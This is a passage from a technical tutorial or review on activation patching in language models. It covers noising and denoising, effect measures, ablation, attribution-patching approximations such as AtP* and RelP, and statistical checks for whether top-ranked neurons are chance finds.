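denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Suppose Y is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If patching a unit's value from the altered run into the original run lowers Y from 3 to 2.6, the noising effect is 0.4. If patching its value from the original run into the altered run raises Y from −3 to −2.7, the denoising effect is 0.3. The two effects can differ, and can rank units differently, because a unit's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

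According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, likewise calls a component sufficient if patching it moves the output towards the other prompt's answer. "Necessary" and "sufficient" suit whole layers better than single neurons. In the example, patching the neuron closes a gap of 6 by 0.3, so the neuron is hardly sufficient for the answer. It is hardly necessary either, because the original run keeps most of its preference when the neuron's value is replaced.

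The choice between noising and denoising matters less for some prompt pairs than for others. Suppose Y is the score of the answer to a minus the score of the answer to a′. Swapping the two prompts reverses the sign of Y, so the noising effect for the pair (a, a′) equals the denoising effect for (a′, a). If the sample includes every pair in both orders, the two average effects are equal. Zhang and Nanda used their factual prompts in both orders. In many other designs, the altered prompt is a different type of prompt, such as one with random names, and the order can't be reversed without changing the task.

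Authors use the same statistical name for different effects. Mediation analysis compares an untreated prompt a′ with a treated prompt a. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the change in Y when the prompt stays untreated but the unit takes its treated value, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this the "pure indirect effect", a usage that goes back to Robins and Greenland. They reserve "natural indirect effect" for Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

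Following Pearl, Vig and colleagues keep the sentence "The nurse said that" and give a neuron its value from "The man said that". The effect therefore has the denoising form, even though the nurse sentence was the original and the other was the altered version. Stolfo and colleagues also used this form: they patched values from one question into another and measured the shift towards the first question's result. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the full effect of replacing a component's value its "total effect", but Vig and colleagues use that term for the effect of changing the prompt itself. Papers are easier to compare if they report which prompt the model processed, which prompt supplied the value and which answers entered the measure.

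### From probabilities to an effect

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias as a ratio,

y = P(he) / P(she),

where "he" is the answer that goes against the stereotype of a nurse. For "The nurse said that", y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. For "The man said that", it is 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect of changing the sentence is the relative change in y:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

A neuron's indirect effect is computed the same way, with y after the patch in place of 13.1. Suppose a patch raises P(he) from 3.1% to 3.5% and lowers P(she) from 22.4% to 21%. Then y rises to 0.167, and the indirect effect is about 0.2, or 0.2% of the total effect. The patch multiplies y by 1.2, while the total effect corresponds to multiplying it by more than 90. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count equally, the patch therefore covers about 4% of the distance, which makes the neuron seem roughly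 twenty times more important.

Stolfo and colleagues devised a different formula. Let r be the result of the question that supplies the value, and r′ the result of the question into which they patch it. P is the probability before the patch and P* the probability after it. Then

IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ].

Take an invented neuron whose patch raises P(r) from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers P(r′) from 0.40 to 0.38. The two terms in the brackets are

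0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 and 0.02 / 0.38 ≈ 0.05,

so IE ≈ 0.28. About 90% of this comes from the rare answer r, although the probability of r′ changed by twice as much. If P(r) rose from 0.0001 to 0.0011 and nothing happened to r′, IE would be 5.

The problem in the invented case also appeared when Zhang and Nanda applied the formula to GPT-J. They found an extremely pronounced peak across the MLP layers and traced it to the first term, which divides by the probability the model gives the other question's result before the patch. That probability is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers. The peak may well be in the right place, but its height is weak evidence of how strongly the computation concentrates there.

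The formula has another weakness, which is easier to see after rearranging it:

IE = ½ [ P*(r) / P(r) + P(r′) / P*(r′) ] − 1.

If a patch doubles the probabilities of both results, the two ratios are 2 and 0.5, and IE = 0.25. Halving both probabilities swaps the ratios and gives the same IE. A neuron can therefore have a high IE even if patching it doesn't change the probability of one result relative to the other.

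This also affects the same-result pairs. If r = r′, the two ratios are each other's inverse, and the formula reduces to

IE = ½ (P* − P)² / (P P*).

A patch that raises the probability by 10% then scores about 0.005, while a patch that doubles it scores 0.25. The formula shrinks small effects far more than large ones, so it could account for part of the fall from 40.2% to 4.4%. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with the absolute change in log probability for same-result pairs, and they reached the same conclusions. They describe this check for MLP layers and attention parts, but their neuron ranking uses the original formula.

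### Logit difference

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, because the softmax function divides both by the same number:

logit(r) − logit(r′) = log [ P(r) / P(r′) ].

For the invented neuron, the logit difference changes from log(0.02/0.40) = −3.00 to log(0.03/0.38) = −2.54, a rise of 0.46. Doubling or halving both probabilities leaves it unchanged. For a single pair of prompts, it ranks neurons in the same order as Vig and colleagues' ratio, but averaging over many pairs can reverse that order. Suppose neuron A multiplies the ratio by 10 on one pair in ten and has no effect on the other nine, while neuron B multiplies it by 1.5 on every pair. The mean relative change is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, but the mean change in logit difference is 0.23 for A and 0.41 for B. A ranking by relative change can favour neurons that matter only on a few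 extreme pairs. Vig and colleagues report that their main results held under several other measures.

Three invented neurons show how much the choice can matter even for one pair. Before the patch, P(r) = 0.02 and P(r′) = 0.40.

| Neuron | P(r) after patch | P(r′) after patch | Change in P(r) | IE | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.38 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.022 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
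| C | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The change in P(r) ranks the neurons C, A, B. IE ranks them C, B, A, and the logit difference ranks them B, A, C. Neuron C comes first on two of the three measures, and it makes both results more likely, as would a neuron that made numbers more likely in general.

When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. Its effect on a probability, however, depends on the starting point. They note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points.

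Measuring effects by probability can also miss neurons that work against the correct answer. In the sentences about John and Mary, two attention heads in GPT-2 small push against the right name. After word replacement, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, but logit difference detected it. The choice of measure also changed how effects compared across token positions. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the MLP effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference.

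The logit difference can mislead as well. In a denoising experiment, the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like an improvement. If P(r′) falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and P(r) falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the logit difference rises by 0.69, more than for any neuron in the table, even though the correct answer has become less likely. Recording the probability of each answer separately makes such cases visible.

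Accuracy is a poor measure for single neurons because few of them change the model's top answer. It attributes the whole effect to a neuron that happens to change that answer and none to neurons that only shift the probabilities. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution lies from the original one, so it registers these shifts too, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

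Many studies divide each effect by the difference between the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = (Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)) / (Y(a) − Y(a′)).

The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it recovers the whole difference. This makes pairs of prompts comparable, but if the model barely distinguishes the two answers on a pair, the denominator is near zero and that pair can dominate the average. Dividing the average effect by the average difference avoids this.

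### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation, whether to zero or to the neuron's mean over some set of texts, requires no second prompt. For a hidden neuron with value z_i on the original prompt, mean z̄_i and value z_i′ on the counterfactual prompt, the three interventions add different multiples of the same column to the residual stream:

zero ablation: −z_i c_i,

mean ablation: (z̄_i − z_i) c_i,

patching: (z_i′ − z_i) c_i.

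Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on "12 plus 5", 3.1 on "31 plus 5", and 0.2 on average over ordinary text. On "12 plus 5", zero ablation lowers the activation by 3.0, mean ablation lowers it by 2.8, and patching in the value from "31 plus 5" raises it by 0.1. Ablation therefore tests for the neuron's influence, including any effect it has on every sum, while patching tests for mediation. The choice of texts for the mean matters just as much, because if the neuron averages 3.05 over addition prompts, mean ablation with that average raises the activation by only 0.05.

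With GELU, an inactive hidden neuron has a value near zero, so setting it to zero amounts to switching it off. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero because, they argue, zero has no special meaning. That is true of an output dimension, but less so of a hidden neuron.

The mean may be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron is near 0 on half the prompts and near 4 on the other half, its mean is 2, and later layers may respond to a 2 in ways that reveal nothing about how they use 0 or 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation inserts an activation that no input produces. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, similarly warns about unusual activations, especially from zero ablation. Patching a single neuron uses a value that the neuron takes on a real prompt, but combining it with the rest of the original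 run may still produce a state that the model never reaches by itself.

A value that a neuron actually takes on another input can still disrupt the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the values of randomly chosen neurons inside attention. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each neuron's most common value. Values from unrelated inputs, such as random characters or generated text, lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%. This is only weak evidence about patching one MLP neuron between two similar sums, but it shows why the second prompt should resemble the first. Values from an unrelated text bring in information that conflicts with the prompt, so the resulting damage reveals little about the task.

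Ablation can also miss a neuron that patching would find. Suppose a neuron activates only when an addition requires a carry, so it is at zero on "12 plus 5". Setting it to zero changes nothing, and an ablation sweep on that prompt would rank it last. Patching in its value from "17 plus 5", which does require a carry, could change the answer.

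## Running the sweep, exactly or by approximation

A sweep repeats the same patch for every unit under test. Once the researcher has settled on the kind of unit, the token position, the prompt pairs and a measure F, the exact procedure is mechanical:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. Store every unit's value, the residual stream after each block, the attention keys and values (the vectors through which later tokens receive information from earlier ones), and F.
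2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every unit's value.
3. Pick one unit, replace its original value z with its counterfactual value z′, and add the resulting change in the layer's output to the stored residual stream.
4. Continue the run from the next block to the output and record the new F, along with the scores of both answers.
5. Subtract the original F from the new one. The difference is the unit's effect on this pair.
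6. Undo the patch and repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other unit.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for every pair, average each unit's effects, and rank the units.

Two quick tests catch most coding errors. Patching a unit with its own original value should leave F unchanged, and patching all the hidden neurons of a layer at once should give the same F as patching all the layer's output dimensions.

### What an exact sweep costs

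In GPT-J, the compute needed for a sweep depends mostly on which units the researcher tests. The table gives figures for 1,200 prompt pairs, the number Stolfo and colleagues used in their main experiment, with patching at the last token only.

| Units | Number | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Output dimensions of one layer | 4,096 | 4.9 million |
| Hidden neurons of one layer | 16,384 | 19.7 million |
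| Output dimensions of all 28 layers | 114,688 | 137.6 million |
| Hidden neurons of all 28 layers | 458,752 | 550.5 million |

These runs need much less computation than ordinary ones. A patch at the last token cannot change anything at earlier tokens or in lower layers, so with stored keys and values the model only has to process one token through the remaining blocks. On average that is about half the blocks, or about 6 billion arithmetic operations. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish all 550 million runs in about nine hours. Rerunning the whole model on a 30-token prompt for every patch would take the same processor about three weeks.

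Testing every token position lengthens the sweep from nine hours to more than five months, because it multiplies the number of runs by 30 and a patch at an early token forces the model to recompute all the later ones. An exact sweep is infeasible for longer prompts and larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of hidden neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

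### What exhaustive sweeps found in small models

The first sweeps over language models used GPT-2, whose versions have between 82 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts like "The nurse said that". They counted each entry of the profession's representation as a neuron, both in the embedding and at every later layer. Among the top 5% of neurons in each layer, those in the embedding and the first layer had by far the largest effects, with a small rise in the middle layers.

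They then patched the top-ranked neurons together, adding them in sets of 96. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons, or roughly 400, had the same effect as patching all of them. Of these, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer. Most of the other neurons added little when patched, and many reduced the effect.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the profession word, so patching that word's whole embedding is the same as replacing the word and must reproduce the full effect. The embedding has 768 entries, less than 8% of the neurons in the sweep, which makes the 4% less striking. The strong effects in the embedding are partly a result of this design and don't show that the model computes gender there.

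The residual stream also makes the count of neurons hard to interpret. Vig and colleagues noticed that neurons with the same index often had similar effects in consecutive layers. They offer one possible explanation, that the residual connections carry a value from layer to layer. If so, the sweep counts one piece of information as several neurons. A sweep over what each MLP layer adds would avoid this.

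In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. In the largest GPT-2, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another, but their measure, the relative change in P(he)/P(she), can produce such a gap without any amplification. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.05 a hundred times, an effect of about 130. Measured by logit difference, each of these neurons would add the same amount whether or not the others were patched.

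As a control, the researchers randomized the weights of GPT-2 small. Changing the profession to "man" or "woman" then had an effect of 0.12 instead of 112.28, and the rise in the middle layers disappeared. The effects must come from training and not from the architecture alone, but this control doesn't test whether the ranking of individual neurons is reliable. When the counterfactual was "person" and the measured pronoun "they", effects in GPT-2 medium spread much more evenly over the layers rather than concentrating in the early ones. Five other models, including BERT, did not show the GPT-2 pattern, and the researchers had no convincing explanation for the difference.

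Finlayson and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep for subject-verb agreement, with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In GPT-2, when the verb came directly after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the top 5% of neurons grew steadily towards the last layer. When anything came between subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the last layer. The researchers took this as a sign of separate mechanisms for short and long distances.

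The position of the patch could also explain the two patterns. Suppose the patches were at the subject, as those of Vig and colleagues were at the profession. If the subject is the last word of the prompt, a patch in the top layer directly changes the prediction. If another word follows, the patch has no effect, whatever mechanism the model uses, because no attention remains above it to carry the change to the last word. XLNet, another model in the study, showed the second pattern for every structure, with effects near zero in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that its training on shuffled word orders prevents it from developing two mechanisms. But XLNet also predicts the missing word at that word's own position, not at the word before, so a top-layer patch at the subject would have no effect in XLNet either.

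In larger versions of GPT-2, the effects had lower peaks and were spread over more layers, which suggests that more neurons contribute as models grow. With random weights, the effects were tiny and close to zero above the embedding. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their top neurons. The researchers had picked this layer because it best matched the expected similarities, so this result probably overstates how well the pattern holds elsewhere. A 2025 study of large language models reached the conclusion in its title, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*.

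A third sweep concerned distributivity, the difference between "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, and "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which leaves open whether Mia pushed one by herself. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. To save compute, they patched each neuron at all tokens at once. Most neurons had effects near zero, but a few had much larger ones. Patching the top 1% was enough to produce the full effect in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge and RoBERTa-large, but not in two other models.

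Patching a single neuron in layer 0 of DeBERTa-v2-xlarge had an effect of 0.67 on the log odds, compared with an average effect of 0.86 from changing the sentence itself. This is only weak evidence that the neuron is specific to distributivity. The model judged all 164 ambiguous sentence pairs to be implications, so the sweep measured shifts in its confidence rather than a distinction it used in its answers. The neuron is also one coordinate of the layer's representation and was patched at every token, so it could be an outlier dimension of the kind that affects many tasks.

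### Attribution patching

Exact sweeps remain useful for small models, but for everything else researchers estimate the effects first. The most common estimate is attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022. It uses the gradient, the rate at which F changes when a unit's value changes slightly. If F′(z) is this rate on the original prompt, the estimated effect of patching the unit is

(z′ − z) · F′(z).

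A single backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives F′ for every unit at every token. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units scored. For 1,200 pairs, that is 2,400 forward and 1,200 backward passes instead of 550 million patched runs. For hidden neurons, the estimate is (g · c_j) Δz_j, the same product used to divide up a layer's effect in the table with two neurons and two output dimensions.

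Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over the prompt pairs. A neuron that raises F by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half scores 2, where a signed average would give 0. They found that a neuron's effects often differ in sign across pairs. Averaging absolute values is useful for finding neurons that matter on some prompts. A signed average is better for finding those that push consistently towards the counterfactual answer. Either works if the exact effects and the estimates use the same kind of average.

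### How the gradient misses real effects

The estimate assumes that F follows a straight line from z to z′. Suppose instead that the neuron acts on the answer through a function that levels off:

F(z) = 4 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the neuron's value is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, patching it lowers F from 3.99 to 2.00, a real effect of −1.99. But the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0099, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −6 × 0.0099 = −0.06, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Swapping the two prompts gives a slope of 1 at z = 0 and an estimate of 6, three times the real effect of 1.99. The neuron's estimated importance can therefore depend heavily on which prompt is used to compute the slope.

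Attention often saturates in this way. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, and if one token already gets 99% of it, a slight change in the input hardly shifts the weights. A large change might move the attention to another token, which the gradient does not reflect.

The gradient estimate can also miss a neuron whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The direct effect reaches the answer through the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the total effect is 0.5. The direct effect is nearly linear, so the gradient estimates it well. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, giving −5.0, the estimated total is zero.

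### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues call their improved version AtP*. For saturated attention, they recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key (the vectors that determine how much attention one token gives another), then use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The change helps with attention components but not with MLP neurons, whose effects may still pass through saturated attention in later layers.

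For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. If Ê_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked, the new score is

(|Ê_1| + |Ê_2| + … + |Ê_L|) / (L − 1).

Suppose the model in the example has 28 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 5.0. The estimate is zero when the neuron's own layer is blocked, and also when any of the other 26 is blocked, because the cancellation remains. The score is 5.0/27, or about 0.19. This is still below the real effect of 0.5, but the neuron no longer disappears from the ranking. The method needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the computation reuses intermediate results.

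The tests covered Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test paired a prompt listing the city Barcelona, for which the answer was Spain, with a prompt listing Beijing. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the blocked passes greatly improved the ranks of the hidden neurons that plain attribution patching had underestimated the most. For two of the three most underestimated neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this cancellation can't explain why it was underestimated.

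Even without the repairs, attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching neurons in blocks and then searching the blocks with large effects. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text snippets. Cancellation also tended to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduced the benefit of the blocked passes. For MLP neurons, they therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for a larger set. They also advise taking the gradient at the neuron's value after the nonlinearity, because F is closer to linear there than at the neuron's input.

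These recommendations are based on noising. In a task about names, AtP* was noticeably worse at predicting denoising effects, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. That test was on attention components, but it is a reason to check the estimates separately for noising and denoising.

### Limiting what the estimate can miss

No repair guarantees that every influential neuron gets a high score. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical test for the lower-ranked neurons, for example those outside the top 1,024. They patch random sets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the sets that contain it with that of the sets that don't. If effects are additive, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the neuron's own effect.

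Suppose sets with a neuron have an average effect of 0.52, sets without it have an average of 0.50, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. We can then rule out, with 99.9% confidence, an effect larger than 0.02 + 3.09 × 0.01, or about 0.05. To bound the largest effect that the top group could have missed, we calculate this limit for every neuron outside the group and take the largest. More random sets make the bound tighter.

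The bound assumes that effects are additive. If a neuron interacts with others, the difference also includes some of these interactions. In a simple model where only pairs interact, the error is p times the sum of the neuron's interactions with all other components, where p is the probability of including each one. With p = 1%, interactions that sum to 10 shift the estimate by 0.1, twice the bound in the example. Smaller sets reduce the error, but each set tests fewer neurons.

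### Integrated gradients and RelP

Instead of relying on the slope at one end, integrated gradients averages it at several points between the two values. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the score of a neuron is

(z − z′) · [F′(z_1) + F′(z_2) + … + F′(z_n)] / n, with z_i = z′ + (i/n)(z − z′).

The order of z and z′ is reversed here, so a positive score means that patching lowers F. For the curve that levels off, ten points between 0 and 6 give a score of 1.69. Patching actually lowers F by 1.99, and the gradient at the original value gave only 0.06. With more points, the score approaches the exact value.

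That guarantee holds only if the neuron moves alone, which would require separate passes for every neuron. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, too few to move hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time. When many neurons move together, their scores add up to the joint effect of patching them, but each score also depends on the other neurons' values along the path. A neuron's score can therefore differ from its own indirect effect even with very many points. Arora and colleagues also cite earlier findings that integrated gradients is noisy in deep models.

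*RelP* keeps the simple formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

(z′ − z) · ρ.

The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats some nonlinear factors as constants. The forward pass is unchanged, and one backward pass per pair is enough.

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number that divides the vector is a constant |
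| GELU, x · Φ(x) | The factor Φ(x) is a constant |
| Attention | The attention weights are constants |
| Gate, u · v | The gradient is halved |

The rule for gates prevents double counting. If u = 2 and v = 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, which adds up to the correct total.

The rules can reduce the gradient's error at a GELU, but they don't always remove it. Suppose patching a neuron raises the input of a neuron in a later layer from −0.75 to 1. The later neuron's output then rises by 1.01, from −0.17 to 0.84. GELU's slope at −0.75 is less than 0.001, so the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change. The rules treat Φ(−0.75) = 0.23 as a constant, so they predict a rise of 1.75 × 0.23, or about 0.40. This is closer but still far too low.

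On 100 pairs of sentences about people's names, *RelP* reports that its method agrees with exact patching much better than plain attribution patching does. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The comparison summed the scores over all the dimensions of an MLP layer's output, so it didn't test single neurons. Attribution patching probably does worse on whole layers than on single neurons, since patching a layer is a bigger change and later computation is then less likely to respond linearly. Arora and colleagues provide better evidence for neurons, because they got smaller circuits of hidden neurons with RelP than with integrated gradients.

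RelP holds attention weights constant in its backward pass, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing them. Suppose a neuron at the word "plus" affects the answer only by making a later attention head attend to the second operand instead of the first. Its exact effect may be large, but RelP gives it a score of zero. AtP* treats attention more accurately, though only for queries and keys. For a patch at the last token of an addition prompt, the problem is smaller but remains, because the patched neuron can still change where later heads attend from that token.

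### Measuring the top candidates again

Whichever estimate researchers use, they should then patch the top-ranked neurons one by one to measure their effects exactly. Kramár and colleagues test neurons in order of the estimate's absolute value, so the search includes neurons that push against the counterfactual answer. Testing the top 1,000 hidden neurons in GPT-J on 1,200 prompt pairs takes 1.2 million patched runs, about 0.2% of a full sweep. A processor that would need nine hours for the full sweep could finish these runs in just over a minute.

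The exact measurements rule out neurons whose effects were overestimated, but the sweep can still miss neurons with large effects, because those with low estimates are never measured exactly. Measuring a random sample of the remaining neurons does little to reduce this risk. If none of 300 randomly chosen neurons has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest do, but in GPT-J that could still leave more than 4,500 neurons with large effects. Patching random sets of neurons gives a tighter check because each run covers thousands of them at once.

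Estimates should decide only which neurons to measure, and the final ranking should use the exact effects. If neurons near the bottom of the measured list have some of the largest exact effects, the researcher should extend the list.

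## Checking that top-ranked neurons are not chance finds

Repeating a patch on the same prompt pair gives the same result apart from rounding, but a neuron that pushes towards the counterfactual answer on one pair may push away from it on another. Its average effect over 50 pairs is therefore an estimate of its average over all prompts of that kind, and another 50 pairs would give a somewhat different figure. Every sweep has a top-ranked neuron, which probably ranks first partly because of the particular pairs used.

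### How large the top effects are by chance

Suppose a researcher tests each of the 4,096 output dimensions of one layer and none has a true effect, meaning that each one's average effect over all possible pairs is zero. If a dimension's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits from pair to pair, its average over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or 0.028. A dimension chosen in advance has a 0.13% chance of averaging more than three standard errors above zero. Among 4,096 dimensions, we should expect five or six averages that high.

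The expected number of units above t standard errors is

4,096 × (1 − Φ(t)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than t standard deviations above its mean. At t = 3.5 this comes to 0.95, so the largest effect should be somewhere near there. Its exact expected value is about 3.6 standard errors, or 0.10 logits in the example. The top 400 units all lie above about 1.3 standard errors and average about 1.8. A researcher could publish them as the layer's "addition neurons", although none of them has a true effect.

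Ranking by absolute value raises the two figures to about 3.8 and 2.1. Sweeping all of GPT-J's hidden neurons, 112 times as many units, raises the expected maximum only to about 4.7. The number of prompts matters more. Using 1,200 pairs instead of 50 reduces the largest chance effect among the 4,096 units from 0.10 to 0.02 logits.

These figures are for units that all have the same standard error. In practice, units whose values vary a lot between prompts tend to have larger standard errors, so they are more likely to rank high by average effect through chance. Dividing each average by its standard error removes that advantage, but then a tiny, very consistent effect can outrank a large one.

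### Measuring the top units on new prompts

The simplest way to detect scores inflated by selection is to rank the neurons on one set of prompts and measure the top ones on another. If no neuron has a true effect, the top neuron's expected effect on the new prompts is zero, however high it scored on the first set.

Most sweeps contain a mixture of real effects and noise. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is s, then

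expected effect on new prompts = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²).

The table gives the results for 4,096 units, with all effects in standard errors.

| Spread of true effects (τ) | Top unit, first measurement | Top unit, new prompts | Top 400, first measurement | Top 400, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

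Real sweeps often have a few very large effects and many tiny ones. In that case, the large effects shrink less than the table suggests, and the tiny ones shrink more. For both, the effect measured on the new prompts is the one to report.

It is better for the new prompts to use new operands than new combinations of the old ones. If "31" is an operand in both sets, a neuron that responds only to 31 will pass the test. The researcher also has to choose the layer, the token and the measure before looking at the held-out results, because choosing them afterward is another form of selection.

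### New wording

Held-out prompts from the same template cannot show whether a neuron's effect depends on the template. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in different templates and, for each sentence, looked for the most important connections between the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Sentences within a group used largely the same connections, while sentences from different groups shared almost none.

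*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports a milder result. The paper compares sets of connections by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. After the prompts were paraphrased, the average index was 0.80. The agreement prompts were not paraphrased, so the two results don't directly conflict.

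Neither group tested single neurons, but an average over templates can hide the same problem in a neuron sweep. A neuron with an effect of 0.6 on half the templates and none on the rest has the same average as a neuron with an effect of 0.3 on all of them. Only the second might carry a computation that the model uses whenever it does the task. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that it may be infeasible to find one circuit that covers a task because the task can be worded in countless ways. For a neuron, the practical course is to report the effect on each template tested and make no claims about untested templates.

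### Agreement between two halves of the data

Held-out prompts test the top of a ranking. To test the ranking as a whole, a researcher can split the prompts at random into two halves, rank all units on each, and calculate the correlation r between the two. Each half has only half the data, so r understates how reliable the full set is. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r).

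If r is 0.33, the reliability is 0.5. Under the table's assumptions, this is also the fraction of a measured effect that should remain on new prompts.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) made this comparison for hidden neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Mishra measured how much ablating single neurons or groups of 100 raised the model's loss on its own written-out reasoning about school maths problems. The rank correlation between halves was 0.059 for single neurons, close to chance, and 0.781 for the groups.

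Rounding error may explain much of the disagreement. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, while a sham perturbation about the size of a rounding error changed the loss by 0.0001. Sham perturbations are useful in any sweep because neurons with effects smaller than the sham effect cannot be ranked reliably. The study covers one model family, and its attribution scores for neurons had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the effects measured by ablation. It also measured general importance over long stretches of reasoning, where one neuron probably contributes less than it would to a choice between two answers.

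The top few neurons can be stable even when the correlation over all neurons is low. If ten neurons have large effects and the other 4,086 have none, the rank correlation will be near zero, although the same ten lead both lists. It therefore helps to count how many top neurons the two halves share and compare that with the overlap expected by chance, which is about 39 for two unrelated lists of 400 out of 4,096.

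Split-half agreement can reveal noise, but not a consistent measurement error, because that error affects both halves in the same way. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that a ranking by average activation was almost perfectly stable across samples of different sizes, yet did not track causal importance.

### How much findings vary from sample to sample

Méloux and colleagues traced this variation to the effects of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, they measured the effect of every connection exactly on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with a gradient-based estimate it often exceeded the mean. They then resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the whole search for important connections each time. The Jaccard index between the resulting sets averaged 0.56 over three models and three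 tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a finding stable.

If a connection's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean over 100 pairs, the standard error is 5% of the mean, so there is little doubt that the connection has an effect. The instability probably comes largely from connections near the cut-off, where small changes decide which ones enter the set. A clear outlier at the top of a neuron sweep is less likely to be a chance find than the neuron ranked 400th.

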